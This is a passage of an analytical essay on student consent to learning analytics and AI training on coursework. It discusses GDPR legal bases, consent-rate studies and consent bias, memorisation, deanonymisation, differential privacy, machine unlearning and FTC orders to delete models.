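Two other legal bases could remove some of the protection Cormack relies on. The GDPR doesn't let public authorities rely on legitimate interests for their public tasks, which affects many universities. They can use the public-task basis instead, but Jisc warns that it requires no balancing test and therefore protects students less. Jisc also expects that personalised teaching may one day be part of what students sign up for. Analysis and intervention would then be necessary for the contract, and the university would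 no longer have to ask about either. That would be reasonable for a course that students chose because it adapts to them, but much less so if every university taught that way and students had no alternative.

### When the model is for somebody else

Training an AI model resembles Cormack's analysis stage, because software looks for patterns in many people's records and nobody makes a decision about those people. A vendor that trains a chatbot on student essays could even argue that it keeps analysis and intervention completely separate, because it will never contact the writers. Commercial interests can count as legitimate, so the vendor might conclude that it doesn't have to ask for the students' consent.

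But Cormack's framework only postpones the student's choice. If her log-ins help the university find a pattern, she can still decide whether it may apply such patterns to her. A student whose essay helps to train a chatbot would have no such later choice, because the finished product is for other people. The vendor would be using the part of the framework that allows analysis without consent while leaving out the part that requires consent.

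The vendor also has less excuse than the university for not asking beforehand. A university can't describe a pattern before it has found it, but a vendor that decides to fine-tune a model knows which essays it will use, what sort of product it is making and who will be able to buy it. It can't predict everything the model will do, but it can tell students these facts and ask for their consent then, which would be much better than asking before they have submitted their first essay.

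The strength of the case for analysis without consent depends on who benefits. It is fairly strong when a university uses old records to help its own later students. Cormack counts benefits to a student's successors as part of the university's legitimate interest. But he accepts that after she leaves, the university needs a stronger reason to keep using her data, and perhaps stronger safeguards, such as full anonymisation. She is then less likely to benefit herself, while the data gets older and remains exposed to security breaches. In his blog post *a data protection framework for learning analytics* (2015), Cormack, then a student and twice an alumnus, writes that he would rather universities followed these rules with his own records than relied on informed consent he gave "mumble years ago".

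He has a point. A graduate whose coded grades help to set the threshold for next year's risk score loses almost nothing, and she probably benefited from what the university had learned from earlier students. The worry about missing data is also most serious here, because leaving out disengaged students would make the warnings worse for later ones. But the university now owes the duty to act to the current student, and it is using the graduate's records to fulfil it. That can justify a very small burden on the graduate, but it wouldn't justify publishing her essays or keeping her tutoring conversations under her name for thirty years.

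The case for not asking is weaker when a vendor uses student data to improve its own product. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles data only on a university's instructions can work under the university's legal basis, but it needs its own basis if it decides to use the data for its own purposes. Jisc's presentation describes the university's legitimate interest as delivering the best learning experience, and says to use the results of learning analytics only for that. Fixing the feedback tool for the university that supplied the essays could serve that interest, but selling a better tool to other universities goes beyond what the university owes its own students.

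Replacing names with codes, as in the module analysis, also protects students less in essays, which may still describe a student's illness or faith. European law treats information about health, religion, ethnicity and political beliefs as especially sensitive. Cormack's framework requires explicit consent to analyse it and doesn't accept legitimate interests as a basis. A university would have to remove all passages containing such information before it could argue that legitimate interests justify analysing the essays.

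Jones's approach is easier to apply to AI training because it doesn't depend on the student benefiting. His example is Piazza, a question-and-answer service that more than 750,000 students were using for their courses, often because an instructor required it. The company used information about their majors, internships and past classes to build Piazza Careers, which charged technology companies for help finding recruits. Jones objects that students typically weren't told how such companies used their information, and his objection holds even though some students may have got good jobs through the service. His dashboard could easily include a switch for AI training, though the switch would have to take effect before training started.

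The case for doing without consent is very weak when the product is a general-purpose chatbot, which benefits these students no more than anyone else. Students don't expect their coursework to be used to train one, and it is hard to call their work necessary when the developer could license text from willing authors. The duty to act doesn't justify using the work either, since leaving a student's essay out of the training data won't cause her to fail her course.

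The duty of care that Prinsloo and Slade describe may require a university to turn the developer down even if most of its students would click "accept". Few students could work out what they were giving away, whereas the university has lawyers and some bargaining power. British universities did something like this when they objected to Turnitin's new licence on behalf of students who would otherwise have had to read it themselves.

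## What happens when students are asked?

People on both sides of the debate about asking students have predicted how students would respond. Cormack expected that students who had lost interest in their studies wouldn't opt in, and Prinsloo and Slade expected many people to keep whatever default an organisation chose. Researchers have since tested how students respond, mostly at universities and mostly in learning analytics.

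### The Michigan email

In 2019 a team at the University of Michigan emailed 4,000 students to ask whether they would let learning analytics systems use their data. *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that 272 students (6.8%) clicked an answer. Of these, 197 (72.4%) said yes and 75 (27.6%) said no. Either click led to an explanation of the study and an optional survey, which 119 students completed for $5 each.

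Half the students received an email with opt-in wording and half received one with opt-out wording. Similar numbers replied to each, but 78% of those who answered the opt-in version agreed to share their data, compared with 67% for the opt-out version. Li and colleagues treat this as no real difference, citing a p-value of 0.39, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. But a standard test on their published counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the printed figure may have a misplaced decimal point, and the wording may have mattered.

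Confusion over the opt-out email, in which "yes" meant refusing, could explain some of the gap. One student explained in the survey that they had taken "yes" to mean agreeing, and the team corrected that answer. Students who clicked and then skipped the survey had no chance to report the same mistake.

In the survey, three attitudes distinguished students who agreed from those who refused. Each extra point of trust in the university, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.3. Each point of comfort with instructors using data to see how engaged their students are multiplied the odds by about 3.1. Each point of worry about how much personal data organisations collect cut the odds by nearly four-fifths. These estimates are rough because only about 25 respondents had refused.

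Students who agreed mostly wrote that they wanted to improve teaching, support research or help other students. Of the 24 who explained why they refused, 15 mentioned privacy or security, five a lack of transparency and four the lack of payment. Many students who agreed had the same worries about privacy. One student who refused didn't trust that the data "wouldn't be used for commercial purposes".

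Li and colleagues made the email vague because they wanted to learn what students already thought about learning analytics, and they say nobody should copy it for real requests. It named no particular system, and the answers had no effect on anyone's data. It also didn't ask about training a vendor's AI, which some of the 197 might well have refused. The students who didn't reply may have objected, not cared, or never opened the email.

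The study also shows how awkward it is to research consent. To avoid influencing the answers, the team hid the study's purpose until students had clicked, then linked each click to the student's gender and ethnicity in university records. It later discarded the identifiers, so nobody could withdraw an answer. An ethics board approved this, and the risk to students was very small, but the clicks were also student data, and the team collected them before explaining why.

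### Who replied and who agreed

Women replied more often than men (8.3% against 5.3%), and White students replied more than twice as often as Black students (8.8% against 4.1%). Among those who replied, the share who agreed did not differ significantly between groups.

That doesn't prove the groups agree equally often. Only 28 Black students replied, and 17 of them (61%) said yes, compared with 74% of everyone else. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but a real difference of that size could also go undetected. The study does establish that groups differed in how often they answered.

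Accounts written for the public blurred this. The headline of a 2021 University of Michigan School of Information article, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data*, suggests that these students refused more often. It is particularly misleading about women, who were more likely to answer. In the article, Florian Schaub, one of the researchers, refers to a "difference in opt-out preference rates" among student groups, but the study found no such difference.

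In an opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed, another member of the team describes the differences in response as "clear consent bias" and defines this as a systematic difference between students who opt out, or decide not to opt in, and the rest. A student who ignores an email has done neither, unless the university has already decided to count silence as a refusal.

The survey is also weak evidence that Black students trusted the university less, a claim that is usually treated with too little caution. Only ten Black students finished the survey, and the p-value is 0.10. The claim may still be true, and lower trust would be a plausible reason for not replying.

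### What the default decides

If Michigan had acted on the answers under an opt-in rule, which treats silence as refusal, it could have used the data of the 197 students who said yes. An opt-out rule, which treats silence as agreement, would have allowed it to use the data of 3,925 students, all but the 75 who said no. The table applies both rules to the counts that Li and colleagues published.

| Students | Emailed | Replied | Said yes | Share in the data if silence is refusal | Share in the data if silence is agreement |
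|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,108 | 98 | 71 | 6.4% | 97.6% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 72 | 57 | 5.2% | 98.6% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 74 | 52 | 4.7% | 98.0% |
| Black | 684 | 28 | 17 | 2.5% | 98.4% |
| Women | 2,000 | 166 | 116 | 5.8% | 97.5% |
| Men | 2,000 | 106 | 81 | 4.1% | 98.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 272 | 197 | 4.9% | 98.1% |

The students' answers make little difference to how many students are covered. The opt-in rule would have covered only 6.8% of students even if all 272 who answered had said yes, and the opt-out rule would still have covered 93.2% if they had all said no. Different answers could have added or removed at most 272 students, whereas the university could add or remove 3,728 by changing the default.

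Most of the 4,000 students expressed no view, so the result a university could announce would depend on the rule it chose. It could say that 98% of these students had agreed to share their data under an opt-out rule, or that 95% had declined under an opt-in rule.

The default affects so many students only because so few replied. If 90% had answered, the default would have applied only to the remaining 10%, and the choice between the two rules would matter much less. Anyone who wants students to decide therefore has a good reason to work on getting answers before arguing about how to interpret silence.

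### Consent bias

The opt-in rule would also have changed who was in the data. Black students made up 17% of those emailed but would have made up only 9% of the data. Under the opt-out rule they would have stayed at 17%.

This matters because a model predicts less reliably for people it has few examples of. Suppose 20% of the students in some group fail a course and the university wants to estimate that rate. With the records of 673 Black students, which the opt-out rule would supply, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With the 17 records the opt-in rule would supply, it is about 19 points, so the university could hardly tell a group with a serious problem from one with almost none. The opt-in rule would make the estimates worse for everybody, but the margin for White students would be about 9 points, roughly half the margin for Black students.

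A real early-warning model would pool the groups, which helps if the same signs precede failure in all of them. If the signs differ, the model mostly learns the pattern of the students who replied. For example, it might learn what falling behind looks like among students living on campus and then raise false alarms about commuters.

In *The Impact of Student Opt-Out on Educational Predictive Models*, Li, Brooks and Schaub (2019) simulated what happens to predictive models when students withhold their data. They concluded that students' decisions can change how well a model predicts for different groups, so a university needs to retest its models whenever the students in the training data change. One student's refusal can therefore make the model slightly worse for other students like her. A writer in Inside Higher Ed concludes that a student's choice to opt out has to be weighed against an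 obligation to support the wider learning environment.

A university can partly correct the bias by weighting, which means counting some students' records more heavily than others. To restore the original proportions in the Michigan data, each Black student who agreed would have to count as about 40 people, and each White student as about 16. But weighting can't supply missing information. If one of the 17 Black students who agreed were very unusual, her record would count as about 40 very unusual people. Weighting also assumes that students who agree are otherwise like those in the same group who don't reply, but disengaged students are probably missing from every group.

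Better outreach addresses the problem earlier. Li and colleagues suggest naming the data involved and who would use it, explaining to under-represented students why their answers matter, having instructors send the request, and perhaps paying more for scarce data. They want more students to answer, whether yes or no, but admit that these nudges could also push students towards yes. They also warn that such outreach can shift responsibility for biased models onto the students for whom those models work badly.

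The suggestion about instructors is the most doubtful. Students are comfortable with instructors using their data, so an email from an instructor would probably get more replies. But instructors also grade them, so someone else should collect the answers.

Schaub says in the University of Michigan School of Information article that he doesn't think the risk of bias "means we shouldn't give students choice". He wants the university to adjust its models and to let students from different groups help write its policy on AI. His colleague Kaiwen Sun would replace the bare choice between opting in and out with "education, consultation and deep consideration".

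This seems right. If Black students reply less often because they distrust the university, collecting their data without asking would give the university a more balanced dataset but wouldn't reduce the distrust, and might well add to it. Colleges could also explain their data practices much better. In a 2021 survey of students by Inside Higher Ed and the polling company College Pulse, 69% weren't sure whether they could restrict access to the data their college held about them, 22% thought they could and 9% thought they couldn't.

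However, teaching students about data use can turn into promoting it. The opinion piece recommends teaching students about the positive effects of data "instead of encouraging opting out", while also listening to their concerns. A university that explains only the benefits is steering students towards a particular answer, so it would have little reason to trust their responses.

### Does explaining help?

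In *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, Sepp (2025) showed each participant one of three statements about data collection at a fictional university: a generic text, a detailed text, or a "nutrition label" with icons, much like the labels Jones proposed for his dashboard. Those who saw the detailed text or the label understood the university's practices better, but none of the statements affected how acceptable participants found the data collection or what they believed about sharing.

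This is encouraging for consent, because an explanation is meant to help people decide, not to change their decision. It also removes an excuse for vagueness, since the generic text led to no more acceptance than the specific ones. But the university was fictional, so participants had nothing at stake, and Sepp describes the study as an initial investigation. Participants might react more strongly if they were told that their own essays would train a commercial chatbot.

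In *Data sharing in learning analytics*, Longin, Briceno and Poquet (2025) asked participants to judge how acceptable it was to share learning data in different situations, then discuss it in groups. Participants became more cautious during the discussion and remained so afterwards. They were least willing to share data with a government body for a collective benefit.

The participants' change of mind doesn't show which answer was better. They may have answered carelessly at first and thought harder later, since somebody in the group may have raised a risk that the others had missed. But groups can also talk themselves into a shared worry. The result does suggest that when students click yes alone and in a hurry, their consent is less stable than it appears.

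The finding about collective benefit seems to conflict with the Michigan survey, where helping others was a common reason for saying yes. The people who commented in that survey had already chosen to answer two sets of questions about learning analytics, so they may have been unusually public-spirited. Michigan students were also thinking about their own university, which some of them trusted, rather than a more distant government body. An AI developer that appeals to the good of future learners should probably expect less goodwill than a university.

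A conference paper from April 2026, *A decade later*, tested more specific proposals. Its 369 participants each watched short videos of three systems: one that described a student's activity, one that predicted her results and one that recommended what she should do. They liked the predictive system least. Their willingness to share personal data was low overall, and lowest for intrusive measures such as detecting emotions or tracking where students look.

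Low willingness here and 72% agreement at Michigan don't necessarily conflict. The Michigan figure covers only the few who replied, and they were asked a vague question. People who can picture a camera following their eyes have something specific to object to. Neither figure measures what proportion of students would let a company train a model on their essays, and nobody should use either as an estimate of that.

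Participants who felt they had more control were more accepting of the systems. This could mean that control makes people comfortable, or the reverse, that people who are already comfortable feel more in control. A company might be tempted to make people feel in control without giving them control, for instance by offering a page of settings that don't affect the most important use of their data.

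### How researchers asked in 2026

*User Consent in MOOCs* (Khalil, Prinsloo and Slade, 2018), a study of free online courses, repeats a checklist for consent under the GDPR. The first item is to keep the consent request separate from an organisation's other terms. In 2026, several research teams working on AI in education did this in real courses, which shows it is practical.

In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) used students' code to fine-tune several small language models to imitate beginner programmers. The code came from a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 900 students each semester. When students submitted their homework, they were asked whether they wanted feedback from an AI tutor. Those who said yes were then asked whether researchers could use their data. Students who refused to share their data still got the feedback,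 and the researchers used data only from those who explicitly agreed.

This is nearly what a fair request for essays would need, and the question came when students were paying attention. The team trained its models on 6,911 submissions from 445 students in one semester, roughly half the course. That share isn't a consent rate, because students could also be missing for other reasons, but it is far higher than the 4.9% whom an opt-in rule would have covered at Michigan. Asking people as they are about to use a tool seems to work much better than emailing them, although a real course and a hypothetical question differ in other ways too.

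The weak point in the students' consent is how much they knew when they agreed to research use. The team had GPT-5 write a first-person account of what each student might have been thinking and feeling before each attempt, then trained the models on these invented thoughts together with the real code. The aim was to help test AI tutors, and the team had removed names and email addresses. But a student who agrees to "research" probably expects her work to end up in a table of results rather than in a model that imitates her mistakes. The team could have explained this by adding one sentence to the request.

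In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written feedback in Japan on biology questions that pupils aged 15 and 16 answered as homework over the winter break. They obtained guardians' consent and the pupils' own assent, and told pupils on the form that declining would not affect their academic evaluation. They analysed the answers of 321 pupils who agreed. They had generated feedback for every possible answer in advance, so the system did not need to send any pupil's work to an AI company. However, the pupils' own teachers supervised the study, so pupils may have felt less free to refuse, despite the assurance on the form.

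It is less clear what students at Arizona State University lost by refusing. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) analysed 142,526 questions that students on a cybersecurity course asked an AI tutor. They write in their account of the method that students had to agree to the collection and analysis of their conversations before using the tutor, and that those who opted out of the tutor could still use other course resources. In the ethics appendix, however, they write that students could use the tutor without joining the study. The two accounts conflict on whether students who refused lost access to the tutor. Students reading a consent form in a hurry could easily misunderstand this point, since even careful researchers can leave it unclear.

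Tompkins and colleagues also checked for consent bias. Only 309 of the 720 students on the course took part, so the team compared participants' results with totals for the whole course. The median share of exercises completed differed by at most 4.8 percentage points in any of the nine modules, and not consistently in one direction. A university can run this check without using any individual refuser's records. It can't rule out every kind of bias, since students who complete equally many exercises may still ask a tutor very different questions, but it is a simple alternative to assuming serious bias and taking everybody's data.

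*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI system at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that questioned 247 students about their own programs as part of a course's regular assessment. Staff told students beforehand that an AI would examine them. After the exam, on 1 September 2026, the university's ethics board approved research use of the results and waived individual consent because the team anonymised the data before analysing it. The team used every student's data. It matched the exam scores to students' grades in their other courses, then discarded the version that identified them.

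The waiver had a clear scientific benefit, because a study comparing exam scores with grades would be less convincing if the weakest students had stayed out of it. Comparing anonymous scores also does little harm, and it resembles the kind of analysis that Cormack would allow without consent. No student's work was used to train a model, because the AI supplier's terms prohibited it.

But the paper also quotes one student's exam answers word for word, spelling mistakes included, and describes another student who couldn't explain a line of his or her own code. Most readers couldn't identify either student, but the students might recognise themselves, and a friend who had heard about the exam might recognise them too. The board's reason for the waiver applies much better to the scores than to the answers. Asking 247 people for permission would have risked a biased sample, but the team could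 have sent one student a single email asking to print her answers, and asked someone else if she refused.

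## What does refusing or withdrawing consent achieve once a model is trained?

Refusing to let a company train on their essays protects students fairly well against disclosure, which happens when a model reproduces an essay or reveals a fact from it, such as a detail about the student's family. It hardly protects them against inference, in which a model predicts something about a student from patterns in other people's data. Withdrawing consent after training achieves even less, because someone then has to remove the essay's influence from the existing model.

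### Scoring the students who refused

Suppose 1,000 students take a course and 900 agree to let the university fit an early-warning model to their records. Of the 900, 720 passed, so the estimated pass rate is 80%. If one more student had refused, the estimate would have been 0.09 percentage points higher if she had failed the course, or 0.02 points lower if she had passed. Whatever the pass rate, removing one of 900 records changes the estimate by at most about 0.11 points. The usual margin of error for 900 students is about 2.6 points, so one refusal would make no noticeable difference.

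The university can still score the 100 students who refused. Suppose 200 of the 900 who agreed missed two assignments, and 120 of those 200 failed. When a student who refused misses two assignments, the university can see this in its gradebook and estimate her chance of failing at 60%, which is practically the same score she would have received if she had agreed.

One person's data matters more in a small group. If only five students have both a full-time job and a hearing impairment, leaving one out could move the estimate for that group by 20 points. Refusals also matter when many similar people refuse, which is how consent bias arises. But neither effect does much to protect students who refuse, since a model trained on too few students like them will still score them, only less accurately.

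In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue that people who disclose something about themselves also expose everyone who shares their more visible traits, an effect they call the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of the few customers who had used its baby-shower registry, then looked for the same shopping habits in other customers' records to predict which of them were pregnant. The closer the consenting group comes to a representative sample, the less any one refusal achieves, and eventually the company doesn't need to ask anyone else.

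The minority can be small. If only 100 of the 1,000 students had agreed and they were typical of the rest, the margin of error on the pass rate would be about 8 points, which is good enough for a rough guess about the other 900.

The argument holds only if the consenting group is typical, and the few students who consented at Michigan were not. It also requires the company to have some data about the person who refused. Target, for example, could predict a customer's pregnancy only because it had a record of her shopping. Students can't avoid leaving a record the way a customer can by paying cash, because the people who mark their assignments know which ones they missed.

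An inference also doesn't always wrong the person it is about. Doctors learned something about every smoker from studies of smokers who volunteered, and few people think the other smokers should have had a veto. It matters more to a student whether the university uses her score to offer her a tutor or to bar her from a course. To protect herself, she would need a right to refuse the score or some of its consequences, and refusing to supply training data doesn't give her that right.

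Economists treat the problem as an externality, a cost or benefit that one person's choice imposes on others. Suppose a vendor offers students £2 each for their records, and each student values keeping her likely results private at £10. If nobody else has sold, selling costs her the full £10, so she refuses. Once enough others have sold, the vendor can already guess most of what she wanted to hide, say £9 worth. Selling then costs her only £1 more, so she accepts. When all the students reason this way, each receives £2 and loses privacy worth £10. Daron Acemoglu and other economists have modelled data markets along these lines and found that people can share too much data at too low a price.

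The externality can also be a benefit. If earlier students' records lead the university to add a revision class, students who refused can attend it too. So the economic argument isn't a reason for students to refuse, though it does make a high consent rate poor evidence that sharing is good for students as a group.

### What a model can give away

Refusing works much better against disclosure, because a model can't memorise an essay it wasn't trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of a particular training passage in a model's parameters, so that the model gives the passage a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. Researchers commonly test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage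 and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

Language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the passages in their training data, according to earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The range is wide partly because models memorise more when they are larger or when their training data repeats a passage. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which researchers extracted rare and sensitive passages, as well as nearly complete copies of some books. Unlike a famous book, which appears on the web many times, a pupil's essay usually isn't there at all. But developers who fine-tune a model on a small collection of essays often train on it several times, which repeats every essay.

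A parent who gets a chatbot to produce a sentence from her son's essay has good reason to ask questions, but she hasn't proved that the model memorised it. If she pasted in the first half of a fairly predictable essay, a model that never trained on it might still produce the next sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. If the chatbot doesn't produce the sentence, that doesn't prove much either, since a model may have memorised a passage that nobody has yet managed to extract.

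Essays put students at greater risk than grades do, most clearly because a leak reveals more about them. If a model produces "B+", nobody can tell whose grade it was, but if it produces the sentence about the father who ran the only bakery in town, anyone who lives there can identify the family. It is less clear that essays are riskier because unusual text is easier to memorise. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that the chance of extraction varies with how common and how distinctive a passage is, while the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites evidence that simpler, more predictable text is easier to memorise.

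### Finding the author

Removing names from essays can take them outside FERPA, but it protects students less than it used to because language models have made it cheap to work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from 338 profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, then used AI agents to search the web for the people behind them. The agents correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

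The agents also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their research, which are more like tutoring conversations. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were easier to find than most people because all had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. Few fourteen-year-olds have a LinkedIn page, but their classmates and teachers already know a lot about them and could recognise a pupil from much less information than a stranger would need.

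Sparks gives an example of how separate details can reveal more when combined. A pupil's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine shows signs of dyslexia. Separately, a teacher asks an AI tool for help with a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a holiday in Maine. Together, the essay and the request could reveal the pupil's identity, her disability and her family's troubles.

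Sparks also reported in September 2026 that no research of this kind had used student data specifically. Since then, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, have tested a way to make students' forum posts harder to match to their authors. They rewrote each post using examples from students who write in a similar style, aiming to preserve both the style and the post's usefulness for analysis. On three educational datasets, this reduced the risk of identification, even against software built to identify authors, and the rewritten posts still worked for their intended tasks. A vendor could train on rewritten essays instead of the originals, which would lower the risk but not remove it.

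Grades and log-ins could still identify a student, because a long record can be unique even if every entry in it is common. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. A list of every click a student made in a course could be just as distinctive. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to this risk in detailed educational data.

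### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one student's data, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

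Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, including her data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Many real systems add a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side, which loosens the guarantee slightly.

The strength of the promise depends on ε (epsilon). Suppose a model trained without a pupil's essays would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain sentence about her father. Training on her essays can raise this chance to at most about 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, or about 3,000 in a million if ε is 8. The promise is weak at 8, although the real risk may be far below the limit.

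Developers get the guarantee by adding random noise. Changing one student's result moves the pass rate among 900 students by at most 0.11 percentage points, so noise averaging 0.11 points is enough for an ε of 1. With a language model, the developer limits how far any one example can shift the parameters at each training step, then adds noise to the shift. The noise makes the results less accurate, especially for small groups. A university would need noise averaging about 6 points to publish a separate pass rate with the same guarantee for a group of 17, such as the Black students who said yes at Michigan.

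The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers a pupil or a single essay. If a vendor promises an ε of 1 for each essay and a pupil submits six, the ε for all six together is 6. The limit in the example then rises from 2.7 in a million to about 400 in a million.

Differential privacy guarantees that the university would have found much the same pattern without a particular student's data. The university can still apply that pattern to her, so if she misses two assignments, she gets the same 60% risk score. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original essay, which the vendor keeps and could expose in a breach.

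The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, makes a similar distinction in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation. It suggests checking whether an inference about a person works equally well after that person's data is removed. If so, the inference comes from the population at large rather than from that person's data. In one of the Board's examples, a bank uses an anonymised set of old loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay. The records can still count as anonymous because the applicant was never among them, but the prediction is personal data about her. By the same reasoning, a student who refused consent would have some rights under European data protection law over her risk score, but not over an anonymous model that produced it.

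### Training again without her essay

A student who withdraws before training begins is in the same position as one who refused from the start. After training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard for machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) but considers it far too expensive for modern language models.

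The amount of retraining needed to remove one pupil's data depends on the model. A university can refit an early-warning model to a few thousand records in minutes. The vendor of the essay-feedback tool can return to the general model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning, which is inconvenient but manageable. A developer that used the essays in the original training of a large chatbot would have to repeat all of that training.

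In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. If the vendor uses 20 equal shards and keeps all of each pupil's essays in the same one, then when a pupil withdraws, it retrains only one of the 20 models, on a twentieth of the essays.

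The amount of retraining that sharding avoids falls quickly as more pupils withdraw. If 20 pupils chosen at random withdraw together, each shard has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of containing none of them. On average, about 13 of the 20 shards lose at least one pupil and need retraining. If 100 of the district's 10,000 pupils withdraw, every shard will probably lose at least one, and the vendor will have to retrain all 20 models. Sharding can also make the product worse, because each model trains on so few essays. It suits pass or fail predictions better than written comments, because the outputs of 20 models are easier to combine into a grade than into a paragraph.

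The vendor could also wait until it next trains the model. If it trains a new version every summer, it can leave out the essays of everyone who has withdrawn since the last one, then retire the old version. Pupils might wait a year, but their essays would then be completely gone from the model, provided the vendor starts from the original general model rather than from last year's version.

### Making a model forget

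Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common method reverses the usual training step. The developer feeds the model the passages it should forget and changes its parameters to make the correct next word less likely. The developer usually also trains the model on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning methods erase information or only hide it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, social insurance number and postcode, and trained a language model to memorise these details. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one of the methods, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when the team used the model's internal probabilities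 to choose the least likely letter or digit at each step, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The method had hidden the right answers by moving them from the top of the model's rankings to the bottom.

That figure is the upper end of the postcode results, and postcodes are much shorter and more regular than essays. The attack also needs full access to the model, which a pupil typing into a feedback tool doesn't have. The vendor's staff have it, and so does anyone who downloads a published model. Hu and colleagues point out that their recovery methods were simple, so better ones might recover more.

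Other evidence is discouraging too, though it varies with the kind of information. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues partly restored facts that a model had been made to forget, just by storing its parameters less precisely. Hu and colleagues found that this barely worked on their invented personal details. According to *Unlearning What Matters*, researchers found traces of the Harry Potter books in a model after an attempt to make it forget them. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a fixed set of tests can't prove that information has gone, because different questions, perhaps in another language, might still extract it.

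Approximate unlearning can still be worthwhile for a tool that runs only on the vendor's servers, because it makes other pupils less likely to come across a student's essay. A filter that blocks certain outputs does the same. But a vendor that uses either should tell the student that it has suppressed her essay, not that it has removed it.

Even perfect unlearning would only produce the model that would have existed if the student had refused at the start, and that model could still be used to infer things about her.

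### Orders to delete models

A regulator can avoid the difficulty of removing one child's data by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained such an order against the classroom platform Edmodo in 2023. The order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* covers models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with children's personal information that the company collected without verifiable parental consent or a school's authorisation. Edmodo had to destroy the information within 60 days and the models within 90, according to the law-firm post *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo*. The FTC had obtained similar orders against the photo app Ever in 2021 and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, in 2022.

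Because the order includes the words "in whole or in part", nobody has to show that a model memorised anything or work out how much any child contributed to it. The order also removes the company's reward for breaking the rules, whereas a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense.

In Edmodo's case, however, the practical effect was probably small. Edmodo neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the FTC agreed to suspend the $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Publishes Proposed Order Against Ed Tech Provider Edmodo*, the terms apply if Edmodo resumes operations in the United States.

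An order like this wouldn't help many of the students who object to training. It doesn't apply to a model that a company built with a school's authorisation, even if the pupils or their parents objected. Because it is a penalty for unlawful collection, it also doesn't help someone who gave valid consent and later withdrew it.

### When a model contains personal data

In Europe, a student's right to have her data erased could extend to a model, but only if the model contains personal data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that Hamburg's regulator decided in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, so people's data rights don't apply to the models themselves. Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) took a stricter view, requiring regulators to decide case by case whether a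 model contains personal data.

A model counts as anonymous if anyone would have only an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, or of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, so they may expect less testing of a model that only a university's staff can use than of one that anybody can download.

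Models designed to provide personal data about the people they were trained on can't be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Polygence's simulated students come close to this because the team wanted them to answer like particular teenagers, but a regulator would first have to decide whether anyone could identify those teenagers.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even the model. The regulator must consider whether the measure is proportionate, and may take into account whether the company could retrain the model instead. If only a handful of essays were used unlawfully, it would be hard to justify erasing a chatbot that millions of people use. If the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running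 it, even if the training was unlawful. The regulator can still act against the training, but students may have no rights over the model.

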